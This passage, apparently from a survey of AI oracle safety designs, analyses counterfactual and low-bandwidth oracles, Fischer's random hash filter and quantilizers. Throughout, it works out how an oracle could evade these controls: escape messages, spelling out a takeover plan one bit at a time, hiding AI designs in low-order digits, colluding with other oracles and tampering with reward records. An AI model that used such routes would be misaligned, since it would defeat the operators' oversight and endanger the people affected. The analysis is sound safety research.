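In practice, the rarer the erasures, the more reliable the other safeguards must be. Suppose an accurate answer scores 0.9 in an erasure and an escape message scores zero, but the shutdown is not quite final, so the message might persuade a reader to go back and record a reward of 1. If the operators erase one answer in ten, an accurate answer has an expected reward of 0.09, and the message must succeed 10 percent of the time it is read to match that. If they erase one in a hundred, it must succeed only about 0.9 percent of the time.

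The operators can make the oracle's answers as long as they like. They can ask many questions in one episode and add up the scores, or ask which result is most likely and how likely it is. For the second kind of question, *F* is 1 if the named result happens and 0 if it does not, and *g* must also be increasing. Suppose three parties have a 50, 30 and 20 percent chance of winning an election. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the oracle expects a score of 0.25 for naming the favourite at 50 percent and 0.09 for naming the second party at 30 percent, so it names the favourite.

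### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the predictions, the companies made 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If people saw the prediction for a company, its profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 7.8.

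The network learned only from erasures, and its error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. Even a network that has perfectly learned the erased profits will underestimate the published ones, because publishing the erased profit as a forecast raises the actual profit by 30 percent. The only exception is the company with zero profit. If the operators asked about all the companies equally often, the network's average squared error on published predictions would level off at about 19.

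For its published predictions to be accurate, the oracle would have had to predict 1.75 times the erased profit, or 10.5 for the company that would otherwise make 6. That forecast is self-confirming, but investors would learn mostly about the oracle's influence from it, whereas they would learn about the company from the erased profit. Publication also leaves the companies in the same order in this example, so someone who only wanted to know which was best would get the right answer from either forecast.

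The experiment confirms that a simple learner trained on erasures predicts the erased outcomes. It does not test whether the design resists manipulation, because the network could neither manipulate anyone nor plan to do so.

### Erasure as a choice of training examples

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) explains the design using diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For a stock forecaster that learns from prices after traders have seen its forecasts, one arrow runs from the forecast to the market and another from the market to the reward, so the forecaster can increase its reward by making a forecast that causes itself to come true. The diagram of the counterfactual oracle contains a second copy of the market, in which nobody sees the forecast, and only this copy affects the reward. The forecast can still move the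 real market, but doing so does not increase the oracle's reward.

Wei Dai (2019) points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that training a counterfactual oracle amounts to ordinary supervised learning, in which a system learns to match its answers to correct ones supplied from elsewhere. An erasure means that the operators have chosen the current question as a training example. The oracle keeps learning throughout its use, and its answer must not affect how anyone determines the correct one.

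The operators wait until the system has answered a question before deciding whether to use it as a training example. This timing is important, as Christiano had argued in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system cannot predict their decision, it cannot tell training from use, so it cannot behave well only in training. The training examples are also a random sample of the questions people actually ask.

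This argument is strong for the system's average behaviour, but it doesn't cover the first serious mistake. If operators erase one answer in a hundred, the first harmful answer has a 99 percent chance of reaching a reader. Wei Dai also warns that a system built with current methods might behave very badly while it is still adjusting to new kinds of question.

He first thought that the design at least ruled out cheating, as long as a secure system only measured the distance between the oracle's answer and the correct one. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that this system would still be a physical machine, which the oracle might hack. Christiano replied that gradient descent would not train the oracle to do this, and that the real worry was what aims the oracle would acquire.

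Wei Dai then considered the aims an oracle might have and became less confident. An oracle that wants a low recorded loss would tamper with the record if it could. One that wants its answer to be close to the truth would leave the record alone, but might break out of its box and change the truth to match its answer. The operators need an oracle that tries to be accurate while reasoning as though it could not affect the outcome, even if it can. All three would behave identically in training as long as none had an opportunity to tamper, so the operators could not distinguish them by their scores. Wei Dai thought the third was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

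Like the low-bandwidth oracle, the oracle must also care only about the current episode. Otherwise it could use an answer that people read today to make the world easier to predict tomorrow, when its answer might be erased. Armstrong's game rules this out, because each outcome depends only on the current prediction. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Ofer described a learning method that could produce an oracle that cares about later episodes, even though the method looks at one episode at a time. The method scrambles the system completely after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. Systems that arrange their own future successes survive longest, so after enough episodes one of them is likely to be in place. Ofer later agreed that this argument does not apply to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to methods that imitate evolution.

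### What each design gives up

Operators of a low-bandwidth oracle give up detail and have to examine every answer on the list. Their oracle also still has an incentive to make its answer come true. A counterfactual oracle can write at length and has no such incentive, but it can answer only questions that a machine can score without anybody using the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs, or the oracle will have no incentive to get the answer right. They also won't get an answer on those occasions, and asking a second oracle instead would undermine the design.

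This makes the counterfactual oracle much better at forecasting than at giving advice. In the earlier low-bandwidth example, the foundation could fund the project its oracle chose and reward the oracle for the results. With a counterfactual oracle, it would have to learn how the projects turned out without acting on the oracle's choice, perhaps by funding all of them whenever the oracle's answer is erased.

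*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that imagines erasures instead of relying on real ones. It chooses its answers by consulting a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen. The real operators see every answer, but the oracle's learning system has to predict how people would behave in a situation that never occurs. Holtman suggests that it might learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which would have told them as little as a blank screen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the answer has no effect. It warns that if the assumption contradicts the system's training data, the probability is undefined, and any answer could count as correct. Real erasures avoid this problem by making the imagined situation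 happen occasionally.

A more basic complaint is that people who read an answer want to know about the world in which they have read it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer and use it to decide how much money to give her, so her probability of success is no longer what it would have been if nobody had seen the answer.

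Heitzig would let the answer influence the world but not let the oracle choose between self-confirming answers. In his example, forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 percent would each come true if announced. The oracle instead reports a range calculated by a fixed rule. It starts with the chance of success if it says nothing, works out what the chance would become if it announced that number, then what it would become if it announced the result, and so on. If the starting chance is 40 percent and the sequence falls towards 10 percent, it reports "10 to 40 percent". Heitzig proves that this range is self-consistent if more optimistic forecasts never lower the chance of success and if people's reaction to a range is never more extreme than their reactions to the numbers within it. The answer applies to the founder's actual situation, but it is vague and leaves out the 80 and 90 percent forecasts, which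 would also have come true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also want forecasts about the actual world. Their proposed system learns from a fixed dataset and never receives feedback on the effects of its published forecasts. It can still predict what would happen if someone published a particular forecast. When several forecasts would come true if published, separate software chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not make them much more common. They specify what the system must do but do not present a working one.

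Heitzig's objection is weakest when people ask for warnings. If engineers ask whether a bridge will collapse this winter, they want to know what will happen if they do nothing. A counterfactual oracle can answer "yes", and the engineers can then repair the bridge so that it stays up. An oracle that learns from published answers would get a lower score for that warning, because the bridge did not collapse. Holtman makes the same point about predictions of risk, which people hope to make false by acting on them. The engineers' forecast is useful only if it leaves out their reaction to it, whereas the founder's has to take her investors' reaction into account.

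## Combining short answers into long ones

The operators of a low-bandwidth oracle can get a long answer by asking many short questions, but this gives the oracle back the freedom it lost by having to choose from a short list of answers. A series of *n* yes/no answers has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so it carries *n* bits. At one question per second, the operators could extract a computer program of eight million bits, or one megabyte, in about three months.

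The bound *mp* applies to a series of answers if *m* is the number of possible sequences. An oracle that plans its answers to ten yes/no questions together can therefore raise the risk as much as one that picks a single answer from a list of 1,024.

### Spelling out a plan one bit at a time

A contributor to LessWrong used this arithmetic to argue that even a yes/no oracle could cause a catastrophe. The oracle answers truthfully until its operators trust it. By then it has worked out a procedure that would serve its own goal if people carried it out. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, so the oracle can deliver it by answering questions such as "Is the first bit 1?" If the operators become suspicious, it answers truthfully again for a while and then makes another attempt.

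One reader asked why anybody would repeatedly ask an oracle that question, and thought operators could easily avoid doing so. Another replied that a malicious user might do it on purpose, requesting a program to take over the world one bit at a time. The two-word list would inconvenience such a user but not stop them.

Operators with ordinary aims can also give an oracle this much influence without noticing. An engineer planning a power grid might ask whether to put the control centre in the north or the south, whether to use one supplier or two, and whether to let staff run the plants remotely. After twenty such questions, the oracle has chosen one of about a million possible grids, and the engineer builds it without anyone having to decode a message.

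A third reader suggested planning all the questions in advance and showing no reaction to the answers. This would stop the oracle from using its answers to steer what its operators ask next. But twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance still have 2²⁰ possible sequences of answers, so the precaution does not reduce the bandwidth.

The other main reply was that the argument shows what the oracle could do but not why it would. A defender answered that an oracle that wants to answer well in the long run would benefit from more computing power or easier questions, and could use its answers to get them. But an episodic oracle has no reason to begin a plan that later answers would have to finish, unless its own reward also depends on those answers.

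### Splitting a question between two oracles

An oracle's reward can depend on later answers when operators split one question between several oracles. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, the operators are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Whether this is safe depends on whether they can check the first half by itself.

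Suppose a water company is looking for a leak in a network of 1,024 pipes, divided into 32 zones of 32 pipes each. A "zone oracle" names a zone. The engineers read that zone's meter, reward the oracle if the zone is losing water, and shut it down. They wait until then to start a "pipe oracle", which names one of the 32 pipes in the zone. The zone oracle has already received its final reward, so it gains nothing from setting up a message for the pipe oracle to complete.

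A hospital choosing a treatment from 32 drugs and 32 doses is in a worse position. A drug that cures at one dose may do nothing at another, so the hospital cannot judge the "drug oracle" until a "dose oracle" has also answered. Suppose the right combination gives each oracle a reward of 0.9 and most wrong ones give nothing. But one wrong combination would lead the staff to release both oracles in a way nobody has foreseen, which would give each a reward of 1.

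If the dose oracle sees the drug from the dangerous combination, it names the dose that completes the combination, because that dose would earn the most reward. The drug oracle can foresee this, so it names that drug. The two oracles do this without a secret channel or an agreement, and each maximizes reward only in its own episode. A pair of five-bit answers can therefore be dangerous even though the operators were right that each answer was safe on its own.

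Checking the first half also reduces the work of vetting, because once the water company knows the zone, it has to vet only 32 pipes instead of 1,024. It should vet them before starting the pipe oracle, because that oracle adds five bits to the five that people have already read, and could still complete a dangerous ten-bit message that begins with the correct zone.

If the mean risk is one in a million, two oracles working together could raise it to about one in a thousand. With the zone already checked, the pipe oracle could raise it only to about one in 31,000, as long as the pipes in the leaking zone are no more dangerous than the rest.

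Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time. Armstrong applied this caution in *Contest*, where entrants generally could not use several oracles on the same problem without justifying it.

### Finding a solution by asking whether one exists

Computer scientists have a standard way of turning yes/no answers into a complete solution. It works for puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose a host is deciding which of three friends to invite to dinner, under these rules:

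1. At least one of Ana and Ben must come.
2. Ana won't come without Cara.
3. Ben and Cara won't come together.

In logical notation, where *A* means that Ana comes and ¬*A* means that she doesn't, the rules are (*A* or *B*) and (¬*A* or *C*) and (¬*B* or ¬*C*). Only two of the eight possible guest lists obey all three rules: Ben alone, or Ana and Cara. The host asks a series of questions about whether a list that obeys the rules exists, instead of asking for the list itself.

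| Question | True answer | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Does any guest list obey the rules? | Yes | Continues |
| Does any obey them without Ana? | Yes | Leaves Ana out |
| Does any obey them without Ana or Ben? | No | Invites Ben |
| Does any obey them with Ben but without Ana or Cara? | Yes | Leaves Cara out |

The host ends up inviting Ben alone and can check that this obeys the rules. A puzzle with a thousand variables would take 1,001 questions, even though it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

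These four answers carry four bits, but each question has only one true answer, so an oracle that tells the truth has no influence over the guest list. If the host had asked for a list instead, the oracle could have chosen between the two lists that work. The number of bits in a series of answers sets an upper limit on the oracle's influence, and truthful answers to the right questions can reduce that influence to zero.

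An untruthful oracle can regain the power to choose the guest list with one lie. Suppose the oracle falsely answers "no" to the second question, so the host invites Ana. The host then asks whether any list works with Ana but without Ben, and the true answer is "yes". The last question is whether any list works with Ana but without Ben or Cara, and the true answer is "no". The host invites Ana and Cara, checks the list against the rules and finds nothing wrong.

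If the only solution had been Ben alone, the same lie would have led the host to a list that broke a rule. The final check therefore detects such a lie when the puzzle has one solution, but may miss it when there are several. A commenter on Christiano's 2010 post about questioning a hostile genie made the same objection. An oracle can prove a "yes" to a logic puzzle by producing a solution, but there is no known quick way to prove a "no" in general. The oracle can therefore choose some of the bits by giving a false "no".

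Christiano tried to prevent false "no" answers with punishment. His operators would ask whether a genie could find a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until one succeeded. They would then ask whether any proof of that length began with 0, and work out the remaining digits the same way. Each question would go to a new genie. A genie that gave the filter a valid proof would go free in another world, and one that didn't would be destroyed. If each genie cared most about its own survival, none would withhold a proof, and the operators would get the numerically first of the shortest proofs that the genies could find.

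This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also described a shortcut that would need about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long, but the final genie would have to send the whole proof.

A reader of *Contest* suggested a way to avoid relying on the oracle's motives. The oracle would supply the shortest proof of a theorem and a second proof that no shorter one exists. A computer would check both and show people only the first. This would leave the oracle little room to hide a message in extra steps. But readers had put a similar idea to Christiano in 2010, and he doubted it was practical. He thought an AI might well be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis but not that its proof was the shortest.

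In *The NP genie*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applies the idea of checkable answers outside mathematics. His genie can answer a question only by pointing to ordinary evidence that would convince any competent person who examined it, such as the location of the wreck of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. He notes that the genie could do roughly the same by saying "hotter" or "colder" while people searched. If each hint halved the search area, ten hints would pick out one of 1,024 squares of seabed. The searchers could not check each hint separately, but a false one would lead them to an empty square, because there is only one wreck.

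One of Aaronson's readers pointed out that people are poor judges of many of the answers they most want. If they ask for a plan that experts will expect to stop climate change, the oracle can give them one that merely sounds good. Many plans would pass that test, just as two guest lists passed the host's, and a hostile oracle could use its hints to guide people to the one it preferred. The reader suggested also asking whether any argument would convince people that the plan was bad, but still thought a hostile oracle would probably lead to a dystopia.

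### Cooperation without communication

Christiano's scheme depends on every genie putting its own survival first. His critics replied that the genies could treat the whole series as one decision. A genie might give a false "no" and accept destruction so that the series ended in a proof containing a harmful message. Christiano answered that this genie would suffer the worst possible fate and could gain nothing from the others afterwards.

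Wei Dai later asked whether each genie might commit to cooperating before knowing whether it would be one of the losers. Christiano had changed his mind by then and added a note to the post saying, "This scheme doesn't work at all." He had come to think that nobody could yet prove what a rational agent would do in such a situation. For example, an AI that wants its operators to press a reward button might hold back because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that whether the real button gets pressed depends on what it does there.

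The difficulty comes from a form of reasoning called superrationality. Suppose two identical programs run in separate rooms and face the same choice. A program that reasons causally treats the other's choice as fixed, because nothing it does can affect the other room. A superrational program reasons that the other will reach the same conclusion, so it compares only the outcomes in which both make the same choice.

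Suppose the hospital asks its drug and dose oracles to answer at the same moment, so that neither sees the other's answer. If both are honest, each gets a reward of 0.9. If each sends its half of the dangerous combination, both get 1. If only one does, the treatment fails and both get nothing. Superrational oracles compare 1 with 0.9 and send the dangerous combination.

Armstrong concluded that superrational oracles would defeat both of his safe designs. Several low-bandwidth oracles could each supply one piece of a design for a dangerous AI, which would take over and give every oracle the maximum reward.

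Two counterfactual oracles would be enough for collusion. Suppose one predicts stock prices, the other predicts crop yields, and each earns a reward only when its own answer is erased. The stock oracle's answer includes a design for an AI that would make the crop oracle's prediction come true, and the crop oracle does the same for the stock oracle. When the stock oracle's answer is erased, people usually still read the crop oracle's, and the AI they build from it earns the stock oracle its reward by making its prediction come true.

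Rare erasures make this bargain more attractive. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.9 when erased. An erased answer containing a design earns 1 if people read the other oracle's answer and nothing if that answer is erased too. If the other answer has a 1 percent chance of erasure, the bargain has an expected reward of 0.99, and it stays worthwhile until that chance reaches 10 percent. Armstrong noted that the oracles could hide the designs in the least significant digits of their predictions, which would make their answers only slightly less accurate. If such an answer earned 0.89 when both were erased, the bargain would stay worthwhile until the other answer's chance of erasure reached about 90 percent.

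Building an oracle that reasons causally does not solve the problem, because other people may run oracles that don't. If the crop oracle commits to including a design whatever happens, and a causal stock oracle can predict this, the stock oracle will get its best reward by cooperating.

Armstrong's proposed remedy has two steps. The oracle first works out what the other oracles would do if it gave some default answer, such as a blank, and everyone predicting it expected that default. It then treats their answers as fixed and chooses its own best response. A crop oracle that expects a blank from the stock oracle has no partner to bargain with, so it answers honestly, and the stock oracle's best response is then to be honest too.

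The remedy helps low-bandwidth oracles only when they answer at the same time:

| How the oracles answer | Causal reasoning | Superrational reasoning | Armstrong's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, seeing earlier answers before any rewards | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| At the same time | Safe | Dangerous | Safe |

When the oracles answer in turn, as in the hospital's original arrangement, the drug oracle can rely on the dose oracle to finish the message out of self-interest. Armstrong's conclusion that causal oracles are safe when they answer together is also a little too strong. In the hospital example, a causal oracle would send its half of the dangerous combination if it thought the other was more than about 47 percent likely to do the same. Causal oracles have no reason to abandon honesty if they expect each other to be honest, but causal reasoning doesn't guarantee that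 they will expect this.

Armstrong also acknowledged that an oracle that wanted a bargain could pretend its answer was inevitable, or that an earlier AI could have built the oracle so that its answer really was inevitable. The stock oracle would have to detect either tactic. He also thought an AI with his remedy would try to design a successor without it, because an AI with the remedy would betray even an exact copy of itself when both would do better by cooperating.

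The remedy also requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. An AI that suspects it may be one of many simulated copies has a reason to choose what is best for all of them, which brings back the cooperation. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle to give no credence to being in a simulation. A reader objected that this works only if designers can control what the oracle believes before it sees any evidence. If they train a system on ordinary questions and answers, a distant superintelligence could simulate that training, including the instruction to ignore simulations.

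In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) was more optimistic about preventing this kind of cooperation. He argued that designers can readily stop question-answering systems from colluding by using many of them, giving them different training and opposing tasks, and limiting what they can tell each other or know about each other. Some systems would propose answers while others looked for faults, and a single honest critic could expose a deceptive answer. He recommended these arrangements partly because designers would want them anyway to improve the answers.

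Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much cleverer than their designers could all do better by cooperating, they would probably find a way to do it. Each could estimate how the others think and cooperate if the others seemed likely enough to cooperate too. Drexler thought the approach was too promising to dismiss without something closer to a theorem.

Suppose twenty oracles each earn 0.9 for honesty whatever the others do, and 1 for joining a deception that works only if all twenty join. If the oracles decide independently, an oracle should join only if it thinks each of the other nineteen is more than 99.4 percent likely to join, which favours Drexler's view. But if they all reason alike, one oracle's decision to join is strong evidence that the rest will join, and adding more oracles hardly helps to prevent deception. Drexler's case therefore depends more on making the systems different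 than on making them numerous, and nobody has shown how different superintelligent systems would have to be.

### Chains of predictions across time

Oracles that run on different days can also combine their answers. In *Contest*, the entrant cousin_it proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict a message from the future. If the oracle's answer was erased, people would wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, perhaps containing scientific papers or the locations of disasters. An oracle that predicted this message correctly would give its readers the information a week early.

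The same entrant saw that this could go wrong if a hostile AI took over during the week. The AI would then write the message, and an accurate oracle would pass it on to people before the takeover. A series of oracles, each passing the message to an earlier one, could carry it back much further.

Armstrong worked through a version in which an oracle makes a two-day forecast every day. Suppose a hostile AI would arise on day 10 if every oracle were honest. The day-9 oracle is forecasting day 11, when the AI will be in control and able to make any forecast come true. The AI offers to do this if the forecast also contains instructions that lead readers to build the AI on day 9. The day-8 oracle, which is forecasting day 10, then has a hostile AI within its forecast period and can make the same bargain. Repeating the argument for each earlier oracle moves the AI's arrival to day 1.

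*Contest* includes a qualification from Wei Dai that a hostile AI would reward the oracle only if it was willing to spend effort for the sake of what would have happened otherwise. The oracle earns its reward in a world where its answer is erased, so the AI there would be rewarding it for a message nobody in that world has read. Only an AI in a different world, where people did read the message, benefits. Wei Dai also thought high-bandwidth oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances, so cousin_it went too far in concluding that people should never use them.

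The chain requires the AI to appear, gain power and reward the oracle before the forecast period ends. An AI might manage this within a year, but would have much more trouble within five minutes. Armstrong therefore suggested that operators could allow an oracle longer answers if its forecasts covered a shorter time. Shorter-term forecasts would be less useful, because people could not ask about next month's share prices or next year's research.

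A gap between forecasts would also break the chain. If no oracle's forecast period included a certain date, no message could pass from after that date to before it. But everyone in the world with an oracle would have to keep to the gap, and people would be tempted to cheat.

Discussion in the contest thread produced a less restrictive rule. Whenever an oracle's *N*-day forecast is erased, people stop using all oracles for *N* days. The rest of the time they can use oracles as often as they like, and they can buy insurance against the rare interruptions. The rule works because a counterfactual oracle predicts only the world in which its forecast is erased. No other oracle runs in that world during the forecast period, so none can pass back a message from later. A hostile AI that arose unaided during those *N* days could still send a message back one step.

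Armstrong also proposed rewarding the oracle continuously, with early rewards worth much more than late ones, and cancelling all of them if anyone shut it down before the end. If an oracle makes forecasts for a year and each month's reward is worth half the previous month's, an AI that takes over after ten months controls only about 0.07 percent of the possible total. An oracle that would otherwise receive 90 percent of the total would do better to refuse to cooperate with that AI if cooperating created even a one-in-a-thousand risk of a shutdown. But an AI that takes over in the first month can offer far more.

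At first, Armstrong thought a chain could only make a hostile AI arrive sooner if that AI was going to exist anyway. He withdrew this claim when he realised that two oracles running at once might bargain to create a new one. The shorter forecasts still help in that case, because the new AI has to reward both oracles before their episodes end.

### Joining short answers with rare erasures

One contest entry used erasures to build a long answer from many short ones. Each oracle picks from a short list, and its answer is occasionally erased. After an erasure, the operators choose a random answer from the same list, act on it and score the result. The oracle receives that score if its own answer matches the random one, and nothing otherwise. With *m* answers on the list and an erasure probability of ε, an answer that would score *R* has an expected reward of ε*R*/*m*. The oracle's best answer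 is therefore the one with the highest expected score, as before, but the operators rarely have to score an answer.

The entrant's example was advice on making a better computer processor. The operators ask one oracle after another for a piece of advice. At the first erasure they stop, try to build a processor with the advice they have so far, and use its performance as the score. With 100 oracles, five-bit answers, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of erasure for each oracle, the operators have about a 90 percent chance of hearing from all of them. If they do, they get 500 bits of advice and don't have to score any of it.

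This arrangement removes the drug oracle's motive in the hospital example. An oracle in the series earns a reward only if its answer is erased, and the series then stops, so no later oracle can complete its message. Bargaining is also hard, because a later oracle can't return an earlier one's favour. The earlier oracle benefits from help only if its answer is erased, and in that case the later one never answers. Superrational oracles that did not know their places in the series might still cooperate, as might oracles that expected help from a hostile AI outside it.

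The entrant claimed only that the combined advice would be much safer than an equally long answer from one oracle. Nobody could vet 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of advice. Because the reward measures how well the processor performs, the oracles also have no reason to avoid a fast design with a dangerous flaw. Training would be very slow too. With 32 answers on each list, an oracle would have a chance of a reward in only about one of every 32,000 consultations.

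## Allowing long answers while limiting the oracle's choice

Joining many short answers is slow, so operators might prefer to let one oracle write the whole reply. As with a list of hundred-page plans, the risk depends on how many different replies the operators would accept, not on their length.

### Length and remaining choice

Suppose the operators ask for the prime factors of a 2,000-digit number, listed in increasing order. The reply may run to 2,000 digits, but the number has exactly one such list, and a computer can check it by multiplying the factors and testing that each is prime. Only one reply can pass this check, so the oracle has no choice about the content of an accepted reply. A doctor who asks which of 32 drugs to prescribe gets a one-word reply, but the oracle can name any of the 32, so it has five bits of choice.

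The oracle's remaining choice is the number of acceptable answers it can pick from, however long they are. This number is one for the prime factors and 32 for the drugs, or two and 33 if the oracle may also stay silent.

Even a proof that a computer can check can leave the oracle a lot of choice. If a proof uses a thousand variables and the oracle can choose between two names for each, it can write the same argument in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways and could encode a thousand-bit message in the names. Asking for the numerically first of the shortest proofs, as Christiano did, removes this choice, because only one proof fits that description, however long it is.

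### A filter that chance designs

Most practical requests have many good answers and no natural way to single one out. An engineer who wants a better battery would be happy with any of a huge number of designs. Fischer's method, which came up earlier in the dispute over insecure databases, uses chance to rule out nearly all of them before the oracle replies. It works as follows:

1. The operators write a program that scores any possible output, and they set a threshold. The outputs that meet it form the set *S* of good-enough answers.
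2. Some of these answers are dangerous. They form a smaller set *D* within *S*, and the operators cannot recognise them.
3. The operators choose a whole number *M* and pick a hash function at random. The function gives every possible output a number from 0 to *M* − 1.
4. They ask the oracle for a good-enough answer whose number is 0.
5. A program checks both conditions and discards any reply that fails either one.

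The operators tell the oracle which function they picked, because it needs to know what to aim for. The method requires only that the oracle did not influence the choice. Fischer borrowed the idea from blockchains, in which computers compete to find data that a hash function maps to a suitable number.

The operators can make a filter like this by flipping coins. Suppose each output is a string of ones and zeros. For each position in the string, the operators flip a coin to decide whether that position counts. They flip one more coin to decide whether the counted positions must contain an even or an odd number of ones. Any given output has a one-half chance of passing this test, so it has a 1 in 2²⁵ chance of passing 25 tests made with separate flips. For outputs of 1,000 bits, this takes 25,025 coin flips, while deciding separately whether to allow each possible output would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

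This filter passes any given output with probability 1/*M*, and learning that one output passed does not change the probability for any other. Fischer's proofs rely on these two properties.

### The two bounds

The filter can fail by letting a dangerous answer through. Each one passes with probability 1/*M*, and the chance that at least one passes cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so:

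P(a dangerous answer passes) ≤ |*D*| / *M*

It can also fail by blocking every good-enough answer. Let *X* be the number that pass. Its average is |*S*|/*M*. Each answer in *S* adds (1/*M*)(1 − 1/*M*) to the variance of *X*, and these contributions simply add up because the answers pass independently in pairs. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity differs from its average by at least *t* with probability no greater than its variance divided by *t*². If no answer passes, *X* is 0 and differs from its average by the whole of |*S*|/*M*. Taking that as *t* gives:

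P(no answer passes) ≤ (*M* − 1) / |*S*| < *M* / |*S*|

Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ good-enough answers, about a trillion, and 2¹⁰ of them are dangerous. If *M* is 2²⁵, each kind of failure has a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. About 2¹⁵ good-enough answers pass, so the oracle still has 15 bits of choice. Other values of *M* trade one risk against the other:

| *M* | Highest chance that a dangerous answer passes | Highest chance that no answer passes | Remaining choice |
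|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁵ | 1 in 32 | 1 in 34 million | 25 bits |
| 2²⁰ | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1 million | 20 bits |
| 2²⁵ | 1 in 32,768 | 1 in 32,768 | 15 bits |
| 2³⁰ | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| 2³⁵ | 1 in 34 million | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |

The first bound is another form of the limit *mp* from the discussion of permitted lists. A random good-enough answer is dangerous with probability 2⁻³⁰, and the oracle can choose among about 2¹⁵ of them, so the bound is about 2⁻¹⁵.

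Fifteen bits would be a lot for an ordinary low-bandwidth oracle, but here the operators have reason to think that all 32,768 remaining answers are safe. The oracle's choice among them matters if the operators have misjudged what belongs in *D*. For example, a battery design might be harmless by itself but contain half of a message that another oracle will complete. Operators who worry about this can raise *M* and accept a greater chance of getting no answer.

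Christiano had sketched a similar filter in 2010, in the discussion of his scheme for questioning a hostile genie. If *N* proofs would be acceptable and each random constraint rules out half of them, *k* constraints leave about *N*/2ᵏ. The operators search for the value of *k* that leaves only one or two. His shortcut for a proof a trillion symbols long takes 80 questions because repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths takes about 40, and finding *k* the same way takes about 40 more. But Christiano relied on the genie's fear of destruction, whereas Fischer assumes nothing about what the oracle wants.

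### Quantilizers

If *M* is close to |*S*|, only about one good-enough answer passes. Fischer notes that the operators then draw a good-enough answer more or less at random, which is nearly what a quantilizer does.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected score. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designers start with a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. They rank the actions by expected score, and the agent picks at random from a chosen top fraction *q*, such as the best 10 percent.

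Suppose human planners are equally likely to choose any of 100 plans, one of which would cause a disaster that the score doesn't measure. Their risk of disaster is 1 percent. If the disastrous plan has the highest score, a maximiser always chooses it. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses at random from the top ten plans, so its risk is 10 percent.

In general, a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does. If costs are never negative, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. Taylor also proved that no other strategy achieves a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same limit on cost, if the designers know only the average cost under the base distribution.

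*Explained simply quantilizers* describes a simpler version that draws *N* actions from the base distribution and takes the best of them. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so this method takes it at most *N* times as often as the base distribution does. The limit holds even if a hostile oracle chooses. For example, operators could collect 32 plans at random from human planners with a track record and let the oracle pick one, which takes five bits. Any particular disaster would then be at most 32 times as likely as if the operators had drawn a single plan.

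Fischer's filter has no such track record. Its base distribution is uniform over all possible outputs, nearly all of which are gibberish, and nobody has experience acting on random strings. The operators therefore have to argue directly that few of the good-enough answers are dangerous. But a quantilizer is safe only if the AI chooses at random, whereas the filter also constrains an oracle that would not do so on its own. Fischer saw this as his contribution, because he thought that if the only problem were a badly written score, the designers could give all good-enough answers the same score, add some noise and let an ordinary optimiser choose.

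*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the limit on harm holds only if there is also a limit on how good the unscored effects can be, because large hidden benefits can conceal large hidden harms in the human average. Suppose half of all human plans have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. The average is zero, but the highest-scoring tenth of plans may all come from the harmful half.

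Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned its score by leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the highest-scoring human attempts. In all three tasks, they did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted. But they clearly beat plain imitation of all the human attempts only in the hopping task, and only with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee. The learned agents only approximated true quantilizers, so these results don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that the guarantee may be hard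 to achieve in practice.

Repeated choices weaken the limit. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 that makes ten separate choices can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as a person to take a particular series of ten actions. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers behave poorly.

### Choosing *M* without knowing what is dangerous

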